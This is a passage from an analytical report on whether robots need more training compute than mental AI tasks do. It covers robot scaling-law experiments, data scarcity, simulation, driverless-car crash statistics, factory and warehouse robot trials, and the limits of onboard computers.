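| Fluent writing | 2020 to 2023 | 3×10^23 to 2×10^25 | text from the web |
| Research mathematics | by 2026 | unknown | text and problems with checkable answers |
| Walking on rough ground | 2020s | about 10^17 | simulation |
| Driving | 2020s, in some cities | unknown | road recordings and simulation |
| Household handling | not yet | more than 6×10^22 | people operating robots |

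Machines learned to walk late, but the training needed very little compute. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used one gaming graphics card to train a simulated humanoid to walk over rough terrain despite random pushes. At about 10^14 FLOP a second, 15 minutes of training takes at most 10^17 FLOP. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, reached a standard target for the same skill in 46 seconds on four H100s, or 2×10^17 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. A one-year-old's brain has performed at least 10,000 times as much computation as either training run.

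The comparison favours the robots, because a baby learns many other things in its first year and the bumps in Bohlinger and Peters's terrain were only a few centimetres high. They have also tested their walker only in simulation. Seo and colleagues moved some of their controllers to a real robot, which danced for more than two minutes and lifted a box. Developers also rarely succeed on the first run. When the real robot falls, they correct the simulator and train again. But even 10,000 attempts at 2×10^17 FLOP each would total 2×10^21 FLOP, about the same as the training run for GPT-2.

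A lack of training compute can't explain why walking took so long. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a simulated humanoid that learned to run in under 20 minutes on a single graphics chip. Seven years later, most of the robots in the first Beijing race could hardly move without an operator's help. Developers also needed simulators that modeled real-world friction, delays and impacts well enough, and robots sturdy enough to use what the simulated ones had learned.

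However, walking is a poor guide to the training requirement for plumbing. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. The nearest comparison for hands is a robot hand that OpenAI presented in October 2019, which could turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. According to Epoch AI, it took 9×10^20 FLOP to train. AlphaStar, which appeared in the same month and learned the video game StarCraft II, took more than 100 times as much. Both systems were narrow, since the hand handled only one object and AlphaStar played only one game.

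Among the skills that machines have mastered, the physical ones came later but didn't take more compute to train. Household work could still require more. Physical Intelligence's newer model, after extra training on each task, succeeded 52% of the time on average at chores such as washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich and unlocking a door. Its predecessor, π0.5, used more training compute than GPT-2 and less than GPT-3, and language models trained with that much compute couldn't do most office work either.

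### What an order of arrival can show

Machines can learn a task only once there is enough compute, enough data, a suitable body and someone willing to pay for the attempt. If they learned a task late, at least one of these was missing, but the date alone doesn't show which. A success is more informative because it sets an upper bound on the training requirement, whereas a failure sets a lower bound only if everything except compute was already in place.

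Lack of money was one of the obstacles to progress in AI and robotics for much of the twentieth century. Moravec found that the computers available to AI and robotics programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Chess was an exception because companies such as IBM and Cray lent their best machines to chess programs for the publicity. A typical AI or robotics program had 500 MIPS in 1998, nearly four orders of magnitude less than the 3 million MIPS Deep Blue had a year earlier. Machines might still have mastered chess first if other programs had had the same computing power.

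Money explains the difference less well than it once did. Epoch AI points out that many of the best manipulation models come from laboratories that also train much larger models for other purposes. It thinks these laboratories can't make good use of more compute because robot data is scarce, and perhaps because robot hardware is limited. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives the related reason that today's largest models learn from fixed collections of text, images and video, while physical work requires a machine to sense and respond in real time.

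The availability of data also fits the table better than evolutionary age does. Recognising objects and walking are both ancient skills, and machines learned them with little compute once they had labelled photographs and good simulators. Legal argument is a recent skill, but nobody can supply quick and reliable feedback on it, and Narayanan still counts it as unsolved.

The two explanations may be connected. Physical Intelligence observes that people don't post instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. If evolution made manual skills so automatic that people never recorded them, the resulting lack of data delayed robots, whether or not the brain's algorithms for those skills are unusually good. A modeller who accepts this should add a separate data requirement and keep the compute requirement unchanged.

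Evidence for a positive k would have to come from a robot that had a capable body and plentiful data but still failed at a level of compute where machines had mastered the hardest mental work. PaLM-SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, contained a language model trained with 2.5×10^24 FLOP, among the largest runs of its time. That model was fixed in advance and chose the next action, while separate and much smaller programs moved the arm, so the system does not provide this evidence. In mid-2025 the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% of the compute of the largest models in other fields, and the most compute used for robot-specific training was about 10^23 FLOP.

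## How robot performance scales with compute and data in experiments

Several laboratories have trained robots with different amounts of compute and data and measured how much their performance improved. These results are the most direct evidence on k, the extra training requirement for physical work. If robots improve quickly with compute, k is probably small, and if they improve slowly, it could be large. But compute can also stop helping because the robot has no new data to learn from, in which case the results are weak evidence about k.

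### The size of robot training runs

Epoch AI compared two trend lines and found that robot models use about 1% of the compute of the largest models in other fields. For the robot trend, it collected 26 models tested on a real manipulation task and fitted a line to the 14 that were among the five largest when they appeared. That line rises about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to August 2025, roughly as fast as compute for frontier language models, so the gap remained.

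Some of the best-known robot models were much further behind, by nearly four orders of magnitude. Training Grok 4 took about 8,000 times as much compute as training π0.5 and 6,000 times as much as training Figure AI's Helix, which took 8.8×10^22 FLOP.

Much of the compute counted for the larger robot models went into training that was not specific to robots. If a network's parameters affect the robot's movements, Epoch AI counts all of that network's training, including earlier training on text and images. By this count, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 used 5.8×10^23 FLOP, but only about 10^23 went into robot-specific training. The count excludes models whose compute was too hard to estimate, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

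The open models of 2026 are not much larger. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) describes a Meta model that took up to 9.5×10^22 FLOP, not counting the vision network it builds on. Private runs may have grown more. According to IoT Tech News, the robotics company Generalist AI has been training GEN-1.5 continuously for more than eight months. The charts in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, show compute only relative to the company's own largest run, so any total is a guess. Eight months on 1,000 H100s at 40% of full speed would come to about 8×10^24 FLOP, far more than GR00T-N1.5 used but only a sixtieth of Grok 4's total.

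Epoch AI concluded that robots lack data more than compute, based on correspondence with robotics experts and on public talks. In one talk, the speaker pointed out that the largest public robot datasets are much smaller than the text dataset used to train GPT-2. Scaling experiments can test Epoch AI's conclusion.

### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes. For robots, a common form is

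failure rate = (F / C)^b + E,

where C is training compute, F is a constant and E is the failure rate that remains however large C becomes. The exponent b determines how quickly failures fall. If E is close to zero, each OOM of compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−b), so an exponent of 0.3 halves it and an exponent of 0.1 cuts it by only a fifth. Reducing failures tenfold takes 1/b OOMs. Researchers use the same formula for the amount of data or the size of the model.

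*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) searched 327 papers for scaling experiments and fitted a separate curve to each. The average exponent was 0.276 for data, 0.246 for model size and 0.141 for compute. Data had by far the most evidence, with 131 curves. All 24 compute curves came from a single paper that covered six groups of tasks and four training methods, and its largest run used 1.1×10^19 FLOP. π0.5 used more than 5,000 times as much, so the compute exponent was measured at a much smaller scale than robot developers now use.

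Sartor and Thompson also report that robots improve faster with scale than language models, whose compute exponent is about 0.05. The exponents aren't directly comparable, because those for robots are based on how often a robot fails at a task and those for language models on how well a model predicts the next word. A small improvement in prediction can take a language model from failing a maths test to passing it, so the lower exponent doesn't mean that k is negative or that mental work needs more compute.

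### From an exponent to a training requirement

In principle, an exponent b and a target success rate are enough to calculate a training requirement. Suppose a run of 10^23 FLOP produces a robot that succeeds at 52% of household chores, and a useful worker must succeed 99% of the time. Physical Intelligence reached the 52% rate after extra training on each chore. The failure rate must then fall from 48% to 1%, a factor of 48. The base-ten logarithm of 48 is 1.68, so the robot needs 1.68/b more OOMs of compute. The table gives the result for several of Sartor and Thompson's exponents.

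| Compute exponent | What it describes | Extra OOMs | Training requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.304 | average when training from the start | 5.5 | 10^28.5 |
| 0.189 | upper end of the 95% interval for the average | 8.9 | 10^31.9 |
| 0.141 | average of all 24 curves | 11.9 | 10^34.9 |
| 0.105 | median of all 24 curves | 16.0 | 10^39.0 |
| 0.050 | the group of tasks that improved least | 33.6 | 10^56.6 |

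The average exponent gives a requirement close to Davidson's 10^36 for all cognitive tasks, which would make k about −1. This match is a coincidence, since k ranges from −7.5 to more than 20 in the other rows. The 95% interval for the last row includes an exponent of zero, at which no amount of compute would be enough. No amount would be enough either if E, which the calculation sets to zero, were above 1%.

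Newer results show that robots can improve much faster than the average exponent implies. In April 2026, Generalist AI announced that its GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on three tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64% five months earlier. With an exponent of 0.141, that improvement would require 11 more orders of magnitude of compute. Even if GEN-0 had used only 10^22 FLOP, GEN-1 would have needed 10^33, about two million times as much as Grok 4's training run.

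Generalist AI had actually used about twice as much data, more compute and several better methods, including letting the robots learn from their own attempts. Better methods count as effective compute, but 11 orders of magnitude in five months is far beyond any estimate of algorithmic progress. The company also notes that it did not reach such high rates on some of the other tasks it tried. Still, the comparison shows that the 2024 average can't be used as a fixed law of robot learning.

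### Variety and precision

The experiments on data are larger and more informative. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They trained robots on different subsets of these recordings and ran more than 15,000 real-world tests. Performance in unfamiliar rooms followed a power law in the number of rooms and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping, and about 50 per room were enough.

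With this recipe, four people collected the data for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in one afternoon. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time in rooms that were not in the training data. The last few percent would take much more data. For the mouse task, 32 pairs of rooms and objects gave a score of 0.93 out of 1, and the fitted curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, or 37 times as many. Each robot also learned only one short task, whereas a plumber has to do hundreds.

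Other studies also find that robots need more data to handle unfamiliar conditions. Sartor and Thompson found an average data exponent of 0.389 for tasks that resembled the training data and 0.155 for tasks that didn't. At those rates, a tenfold cut in failures would take 2.6 orders of magnitude more data for familiar tasks and 6.5 for unfamiliar ones. Part of the reason may be that robot recordings are so alike. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that much of a robot dataset is effectively the same data repeated, so the number of hours overstates how much a robot can learn from it.

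Precision can raise the training requirement even more. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their fitted curves using base-two logarithms, which makes their separate fits agree.

| Clearance | Data exponent | Demonstrations for 90% success | Demonstrations for 99% success |
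|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 3,300 | 80,000 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 10,000 | 540,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 36,000 | 4 million |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 200,000 | 140 million |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 25 million | 5 trillion |

The study's training sets had at most a few thousand demonstrations, so nearly all of these figures are extrapolations. Still, tightening the clearance from 10 to 4 millimetres raises the estimated data needed for 90% success by almost four orders of magnitude, although the peg, the arm and the movement are the same. If k depends this strongly on tolerance, a single value for all sensorimotor tasks describes manual work poorly.

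The figure of five trillion demonstrations applies only to imitation, and engineers have other ways to make robots precise. Xu and colleagues point out that factories have traditionally relied on exact models of the robot and its surroundings, which need no demonstrations. In their experiments, better equipment also helped. Their fitted law has a limit that more data cannot overcome, which was 2.35 mm for an arm with a camera on its wrist and 3.85 mm for one without. According to the law, an arm with the camera can learn a task with a clearance of 3 mm from a finite amount of data, but an arm without it can never learn the task, so whether the training requirement is finite depends on the equipment as well as the task.

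### Larger models on the same data

If data is scarce, enlarging the model should help only up to a point. Zholus and colleagues tested this with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change if a robot makes a given movement. The robot plans by predicting the results of many possible movements and choosing the one whose result looks most like a photograph of the goal. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets totaling 6,692 hours of robot activity. In a simulated kitchen, new skills appeared as compute increased.

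| Skill | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the hand to a chosen position | about 10^20 FLOP |
| Doing so without dropping an object | about 3×10^20 FLOP |
| Reaching around an obstacle | about 10^21 FLOP, with little further gain after 10^22 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10^22 FLOP |

The skills in the table are all elementary, yet their compute requirements span two orders of magnitude. The requirements rise as the robot has to understand more about the objects around it, so the difficult parts of manual work could require far more compute. But 10^22 FLOP is small by 2026 standards, about 1/50,000 of Grok 4's training run. On a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere.

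A curve fitted to the models with up to two billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the models with four and eight billion. According to the curve, the largest models were close to the lowest error they could reach with their training data and methods, so another tenfold increase in compute would reduce their error only slightly. The curve can't predict the effect of 10^30 FLOP with better data. Training methods also affect the lowest reachable error, which fell when Zholus and colleagues finished the training with sharper images and predictions ten steps ahead instead of two.

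Driving is a useful comparison because car companies have much more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Over about two orders of magnitude of compute, the models' predictions improved as a power law, and so did their driving in simulation. There were signs of a floor here too.

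At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so more of the compute went into processing examples. The optimal number of examples grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44. If that relation continued, six more OOMs of compute would need about 440 times as many examples. A modeller who uses both a compute and a data requirement could link them by adding about 0.44 OOMs of data for each extra OOM of compute. The exponent may be quite different for manipulation tasks, because it comes from driving alone and the models received a prepared description of the road and its users rather than raw camera images.

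Generalist AI draws almost the opposite conclusion about model size. When trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data, its models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion continued to improve. Researchers had seen language models stall this way only at around ten million parameters. The company links this to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical intelligence may have "a higher activation threshold in terms of compute".

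This is the clearest claim for a positive k from any robotics laboratory, and k could be large. If a network 100 times larger also needs 100 times as much data, the threshold would be four OOMs higher. But the threshold is where a model begins to make good use of a large dataset, while k compares the hardest physical task with the hardest mental task. Physical work could have a high entry requirement even if its hardest task needs less compute than original science. A model with seven billion parameters is also small next to the leading language models, so the result doesn't show that physical work needs more compute than they already use.

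### What carries over from language and video

Robots may not need to learn everything from physical experience. If training on text, images and video also improves their manual skills, each larger language model brings robots closer to full automation, and the same growth in general AI compute can be used to forecast when physical tasks will be automated. If little of that training carries over, physical tasks need a separate forecast.

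Visual skills learned from ordinary photographs transfer well to robots. Lin and colleagues trained a water-pouring robot with a vision network pretrained on such photographs, and it scored 0.90. The same network without pretraining scored 0.03. Making the vision network larger raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90, while enlarging the part that generates movements made no clear difference. For this simple task, most of the benefit of scale came from the vision network, which developers can improve without robots.

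Training on images and text appears to help much less with movement. Physical Intelligence gave a standard model trained on images and text the same practice at household chores as its own robot model, which had already learned from many other robot tasks. The practice usually lasted less than nine hours per chore. The standard model never completed a chore and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the robot model.

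Even instructions can transfer less well than expected. Zholus and colleagues found that π0.5 picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in 53% of attempts, but never succeeded when the instruction was only to lift one. They suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in the robot recordings used to adapt the model to the arm they tested. Language models handle the word easily, so π0.5 probably already represented its meaning but had not learned to connect it to the movement.

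Recordings of people using their hands may be a much better source of training data. Generalist AI trained GEN-1 on more than 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wore while they worked, and none of it came from robots. GEN-1 then needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
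| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 differs from GEN-0 in too many ways to attribute the change in performance between them to data. The comparison between GEN-0 and no pretraining is cleaner and shows a large benefit from human recordings. Other estimates are smaller. *Physical AI* cites a 2026 study of skilled manipulation in which pretraining on other tasks cut the data needed for a new one by a factor of three to five, or about 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs. Results were mixed when the robot had no practice at the new task.

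The benefit may grow with scale. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a robot that can copy a new task after a single example, without further training. IoT Tech News reports that as pretraining continued, the training needed to adapt the model to a new task fell from hundreds of steps to a single step on one minute of data. The tasks are short and simple, but language models also became able to learn from examples as they grew larger.

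Generalist AI's dataset contains 500,000 hours of experience, about as much as a person gets in 86 years of being awake for 16 hours a day. The public data used to train RoboJEPA amounts to little more than one year, which is less than a small child has. GEN-1 has more experience than a plumber but still can't do a plumber's job. This must be partly because human experience is of higher quality, since a person chooses what to try next and feels the result. But GEN-1's shortfall also supports Erdil's view that the brain has better algorithms for learning movement. It doesn't show that this advantage is larger for movement than for science, which a positive k requires.

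Overall, the experiments support modelling robot progress as a mixture of general AI progress and growth in physical data. A robot's ability to recognise objects and follow instructions should improve with general AI, but its ability to handle objects depends on physical data that language-model developers don't collect. A model that ties robots only to general AI progress would predict full automation too early unless the supply of physical data also grows quickly.

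### Turning compute into data

Simulation could remove that dependence because a computer can generate practice as fast as its chips allow. This has worked well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, which then worked on real robots without further training. A developer with a new walking robot may therefore need more compute but no physical data.

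Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. Simulating walking mostly requires a good model of the robot's body and the ground, whereas Physical Intelligence's chores involved peanut butter, wet sponges and plastic bags that stick together. If a simulated sponge bends incorrectly, the robot may learn a movement that fails on a real one. Sartor and Thompson call this gap between simulation and reality an unsolved problem, and Xu and colleagues have not yet tested their peg-insertion results on a physical arm.

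Developers can also train a simulator on video instead of programming it. NVIDIA used its Cosmos world models to produce training data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. According to Epoch AI, the largest Cosmos model took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, around 20 times the 1.4×10^23 FLOP for the robot model. Epoch AI's comparison of robot and frontier models leaves out the compute used to generate data, so it understates the total compute behind robot models.

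This matters for k because a shortage of data can become a demand for compute. If simulation replaces a million hours of practice, the robot needs less data but perhaps several orders of magnitude more compute. Learned simulators also need real-world recordings, and RoboJEPA, a learned simulator, has already gained most of what it can from the public ones. Developers will probably have to collect more recordings for skills such as scrubbing a pan.

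Predicting the results of movements also takes time while the robot is working. Zholus and colleagues run thousands of predictions for each plan, and even spread across several chips, this takes their largest model several seconds. That delay is acceptable for moving a cup but not for catching one, which supports the earlier suggestion that computing for longer during use can replace less of the training in physical tasks than in other tasks.

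### Why robot runs are still small

Robot training runs may be small because manual work has a low training requirement, in which case developers would gain little from larger runs and k would be zero or negative. Or they may be small because there isn't enough data for larger runs, even though larger runs would help a great deal. The training requirement would then be high despite the small size of current runs.

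Extra compute soon stopped helping RoboJEPA, which was trained on a small dataset. This could be because the training requirement is low or because there was too little data. Tests on larger datasets could distinguish the two explanations. If the requirement is low, small models should do about as well as large ones however much data they have. If data was the obstacle, larger models should start to outperform small ones as the dataset grows.

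Generalist AI's results favour a shortage of data as the explanation. GEN-0 had about 40 times as much recorded activity as RoboJEPA, and with that much data the larger models did perform better than the smaller ones. GEN-1.5's errors were still falling after eight months of training. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady gains across 25 tasks and three types of robot as the pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The small training runs of 2025 are therefore poor evidence that physical work needs little compute.

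The same results suggest that simple handling has a low training requirement. GEN-1 folds boxes and packs phones reliably, probably with far less compute than the leading language models use. The simplest version of a higher requirement adds several OOMs to every sensorimotor task, which would put the automation of these jobs years in the future even though robots can already do them. If k is positive, it should apply only to difficult physical work, such as repairs in cramped and unfamiliar places, where nobody has yet trained a robot with both plentiful data and frontier compute.

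If data is the constraint, robot training could catch up quickly once developers have more of it. They could rent existing chips, using up what Epoch AI calls a "compute overhang", and the date of full automation would depend mainly on how fast they collect data.

Generalist AI's dataset grew from 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours in five months, a rate of at least 0.6 OOMs a year. At that rate, collecting 10,000 times as much data would take six to seven years, compared with 13 years if the data doubled every year. The total would be about five billion hours, which 2.5 million people could record in a year of full-time work. If the company instead kept adding 10,000 hours a week, reaching that total would take almost 10,000 years.

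Robots could eventually collect the data themselves. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe how a robot improves before deployment, or how it does better on a single attempt by computing for longer. They don't cover a robot that keeps what it learns on one job and uses it on the next. A million robots each working 5,000 hours a year would record five billion hours of data annually, but this would require a million jobs that robots can already do.

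## What working robots and driverless cars show

Robots and driverless cars that already work for paying customers give some idea of what limits automation outside the laboratory, which could be training compute, the machine's onboard computer, its reliability or its body. Driving is the best-documented case because companies have to report their crashes. It also uses a body, the ordinary car, that has worked well for a century.

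### Driverless cars

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brake. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The public service came 25 years after the minivan had steered itself for nearly the whole trip.

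*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
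| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In the last row, the driverless cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. In an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers found similar results for injuries, with 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Crashes that people would normally report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco.

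Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have had problems. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". According to Sataua, three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July, but the department found that the cars still entered construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

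When a driverless car enters a closed lane, it has failed to recognise an unusual scene or to work out what the scene requires. This is closer to a lack of common sense than a lack of dexterity, since the car has no trouble steering. The car's hardware seems to matter even less, although it can fail. When the newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from the months before mid-2025, the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

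Waymo doesn't publish the total compute behind its driving software, so its record doesn't show how much training compute driving requires. But the company had capable hardware, a great deal of data and plenty of money for years before it could remove the driver, and it still lacks reliability in rare situations on freeways.

### How a reliability standard raises the training requirement

Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. To match them, a driverless car has to complete more than 99.999% of its miles without one. A robot that folds boxes correctly 99% of the time is useful, but a car with the same success rate per mile would have an injury crash about every hundred miles.

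If robots follow a scaling law with exponent b, each tenfold cut in failures takes 1/b OOMs of extra compute. Going from 99% to 99.99% success reduces failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000, which is two tenfold cuts and so takes 2/b OOMs. The table shows the extra compute for two values of b, and the wait in years if effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year.

| Required success rate | Extra compute if b = 0.3 | Extra compute if b = 0.14 |
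|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | none |
| 99.9% | 3.3 OOMs (2.8 years) | 7.1 OOMs (6 years) |
| 99.99% | 6.7 OOMs (5.6 years) | 14.3 OOMs (12 years) |
| 99.999% | 10 OOMs (8.3 years) | 21.4 OOMs (18 years) |

Both exponents are close to Sartor and Thompson's averages, which recent robots have easily beaten, so the estimated waits are probably too long. Even so, the choice of reliability standard can matter more than the choice of k. With the more favourable exponent, two extra nines of reliability add more than twice as much to the wait as a k of three does.

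A second attempt can sometimes achieve the same improvement with little extra work. If a robot drops one phone in 100, notices each drop, and fails on one retry in 100, it fails on only one phone in 10,000. A few extra seconds per retry then replace 6.7 OOMs of training. This only works if the robot can detect the mistake and undo it, and some mistakes, such as a plumber cracking a pipe inside a wall, can't be fixed by simply starting again.

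Mental tasks also differ in how much reliability they need. An AI that writes software can run the program, find the error and correct it, so a failure rate of 1% on each attempt may be fine. An AI that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs may be unable to correct a mistake in time, because nobody notices it until a patient is ill. Folding towels needs less reliability than checking prescriptions, even though it is physical work. The extra training requirement depends on how much harm a failure does, so a modeller who adds it to every sensorimotor task will add it to many tasks that don't need it.

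A strict reliability standard raises the training requirements for physical tasks and the hardest mental tasks equally, leaving k unchanged, if errors are equally serious in both and failure rates fall equally fast with compute. It would raise k if physical skills improved more slowly. With exponents from the table of 0.14 for physical work and 0.3 for mental work, moving both from 99% to 99.99% reliability would add 7.6 OOMs to k. But nobody has measured the two exponents on comparable tasks, and mental skills could just as well be the ones that improve more slowly.

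The standard may also rise. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is about three quarters of an order of magnitude. Reaching two orders of magnitude would take another 18-fold cut, which would require 4.2 OOMs more compute if b is 0.3 and 8.9 if it is 0.14.

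Better driving software might never reach the hundredfold target of 0.04 per million miles for all crashes, however much compute went into it, because training can't prevent every crash while people drive the other cars. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear collisions alone account for 88 injury crashes, or 0.32 per million miles. Most of these are probably other drivers' mistakes. *Rise of the machines*, the institute's study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

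### Robots in warehouses, factories and homes

Warehouse robots have become much faster in ten years. At a contest that Amazon held in 2015, the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). A person could do a harder version of the job at about 400 items an hour with hardly any errors. In March 2025, Amazon's robots put 224 items an hour into fabric shelves, while people on the same floor put in 243, according to the company's technical report *Stow* (2025). The two jobs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the robots went from less than a tenth of human speed to more than nine tenths.

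Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists who put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. The companies achieve this partly by making the work easier. Amazon's Vulcan robot stays in one place in an area without people and signals for help with the few items it can't handle.

Outside warehouses, most of the available figures come from the robots' makers. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports trials by two Chinese companies, Aitu and PIABOT. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) covers the American company Figure's home tests of its humanoids. PhAIL, a test of four publicly available robot models, is more independent because its developer didn't make the models. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) explains the method and results, and slides from *Nebius Build Berlin*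 (2026) show how often the robots needed help.

| Robot and task | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA robot folding napkins | 99.4% over 24 hours, with no human help | about 60% | Rivière and Denain |
| Aitu robots separating pieces of fabric | 97%, for one type of fabric | not given | Xinhua |
| PIABOT's G2 in an electronics factory | no errors in 2,283 tasks | not given | Xinhua |
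| G2 tapping holes in seat-belt parts | not given | up to 140% | Xinhua |
| Figure's humanoids doing chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | not given | Salvador |
| Best PhAIL model moving objects between bins | human help about every 4 minutes | about 14% | Arkhangelskiy, *Nebius Build Berlin* |

The highest success rates come from robots that repeat one task in one place. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that its robots do individual steps well but can't yet run a whole production process without people. The seat-belt robot's speed isn't typical of humanoids. People in car factories were still faster than humanoids in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

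Robots can partly make up for low speed by working longer hours. Rivière and Denain find that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. At 40% of human speed, it would do as much in that time as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

PhAIL is the most useful of these tests for separating control from the body. A robot arm with a two-finger gripper moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. *Introducing PhAIL* explains that the operator doesn't know which model is running. People operating the same arm and gripper remotely were about seven times as fast per item as the best model. This difference must come from perception and control, unless the people could see more than the robot's cameras did. Better hands might help both people and models without closing the gap between them.

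A robot that needs help every four minutes would need it 120 times in an eight-hour shift, so someone would have to stay close by. The test used the developers' default settings to adapt each model, and a company that spent months on this one task could probably do much better.

Figure's results suggest that data is a constraint. Its humanoids completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, where a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Adding the recordings thus raised the success rate about sixfold, which could not have happened if the robot's body had been the main obstacle.

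The G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in one day at the electronics factory, but that is only enough to be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.13%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 consecutive tasks without an error, or 13 such days. For a car, the same kind of proof takes tens or hundreds of millions of miles. Meeting a strict standard therefore takes compute, and verifying that it has been met takes road or factory testing that a larger training run can't shorten.

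Hardware limits robots that move around without a cable. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots operate for at most two hours on a battery. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

### Computers that a robot can carry

Batteries also limit how much computing a robot can do, as does the speed at which it must react. A robot controls its movements by repeatedly reading its sensors, choosing a movement and sending commands to its motors. To keep its balance or hold on to a slipping plate, it may have to do this hundreds of times a second, which leaves a few milliseconds for each cycle.

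Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, performs about 10^15 operations a second on four-bit numbers. That is about the same as Carlsmith's figure for the human brain, although four-bit numbers are much less precise than the ones he had in mind. The Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory and uses 40 to 130 watts, while an H100 uses up to 700. A humanoid with a two-kilowatt-hour battery and motors that use 400 watts would run for five hours with the computer off, just under four with a Thor at full power, and 20 minutes with eight H100s.

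Memory bandwidth often limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does. The chip usually has to read every parameter of the network to choose a movement, and Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second. The table assumes one byte per parameter.

| Size of network | Time to read it once | Most decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4 milliseconds | 273 |
| 7 billion | 26 milliseconds | 39 |
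| 100 billion | 370 milliseconds | 3 |
| 1 trillion | does not fit in memory | none |

Developers can train a network with 100 billion parameters, but a robot that relied on it for every movement would react too slowly to catch a falling cup. Delay also matters in a driverless car, which at 65 miles an hour travels almost 11 metres in 370 milliseconds.

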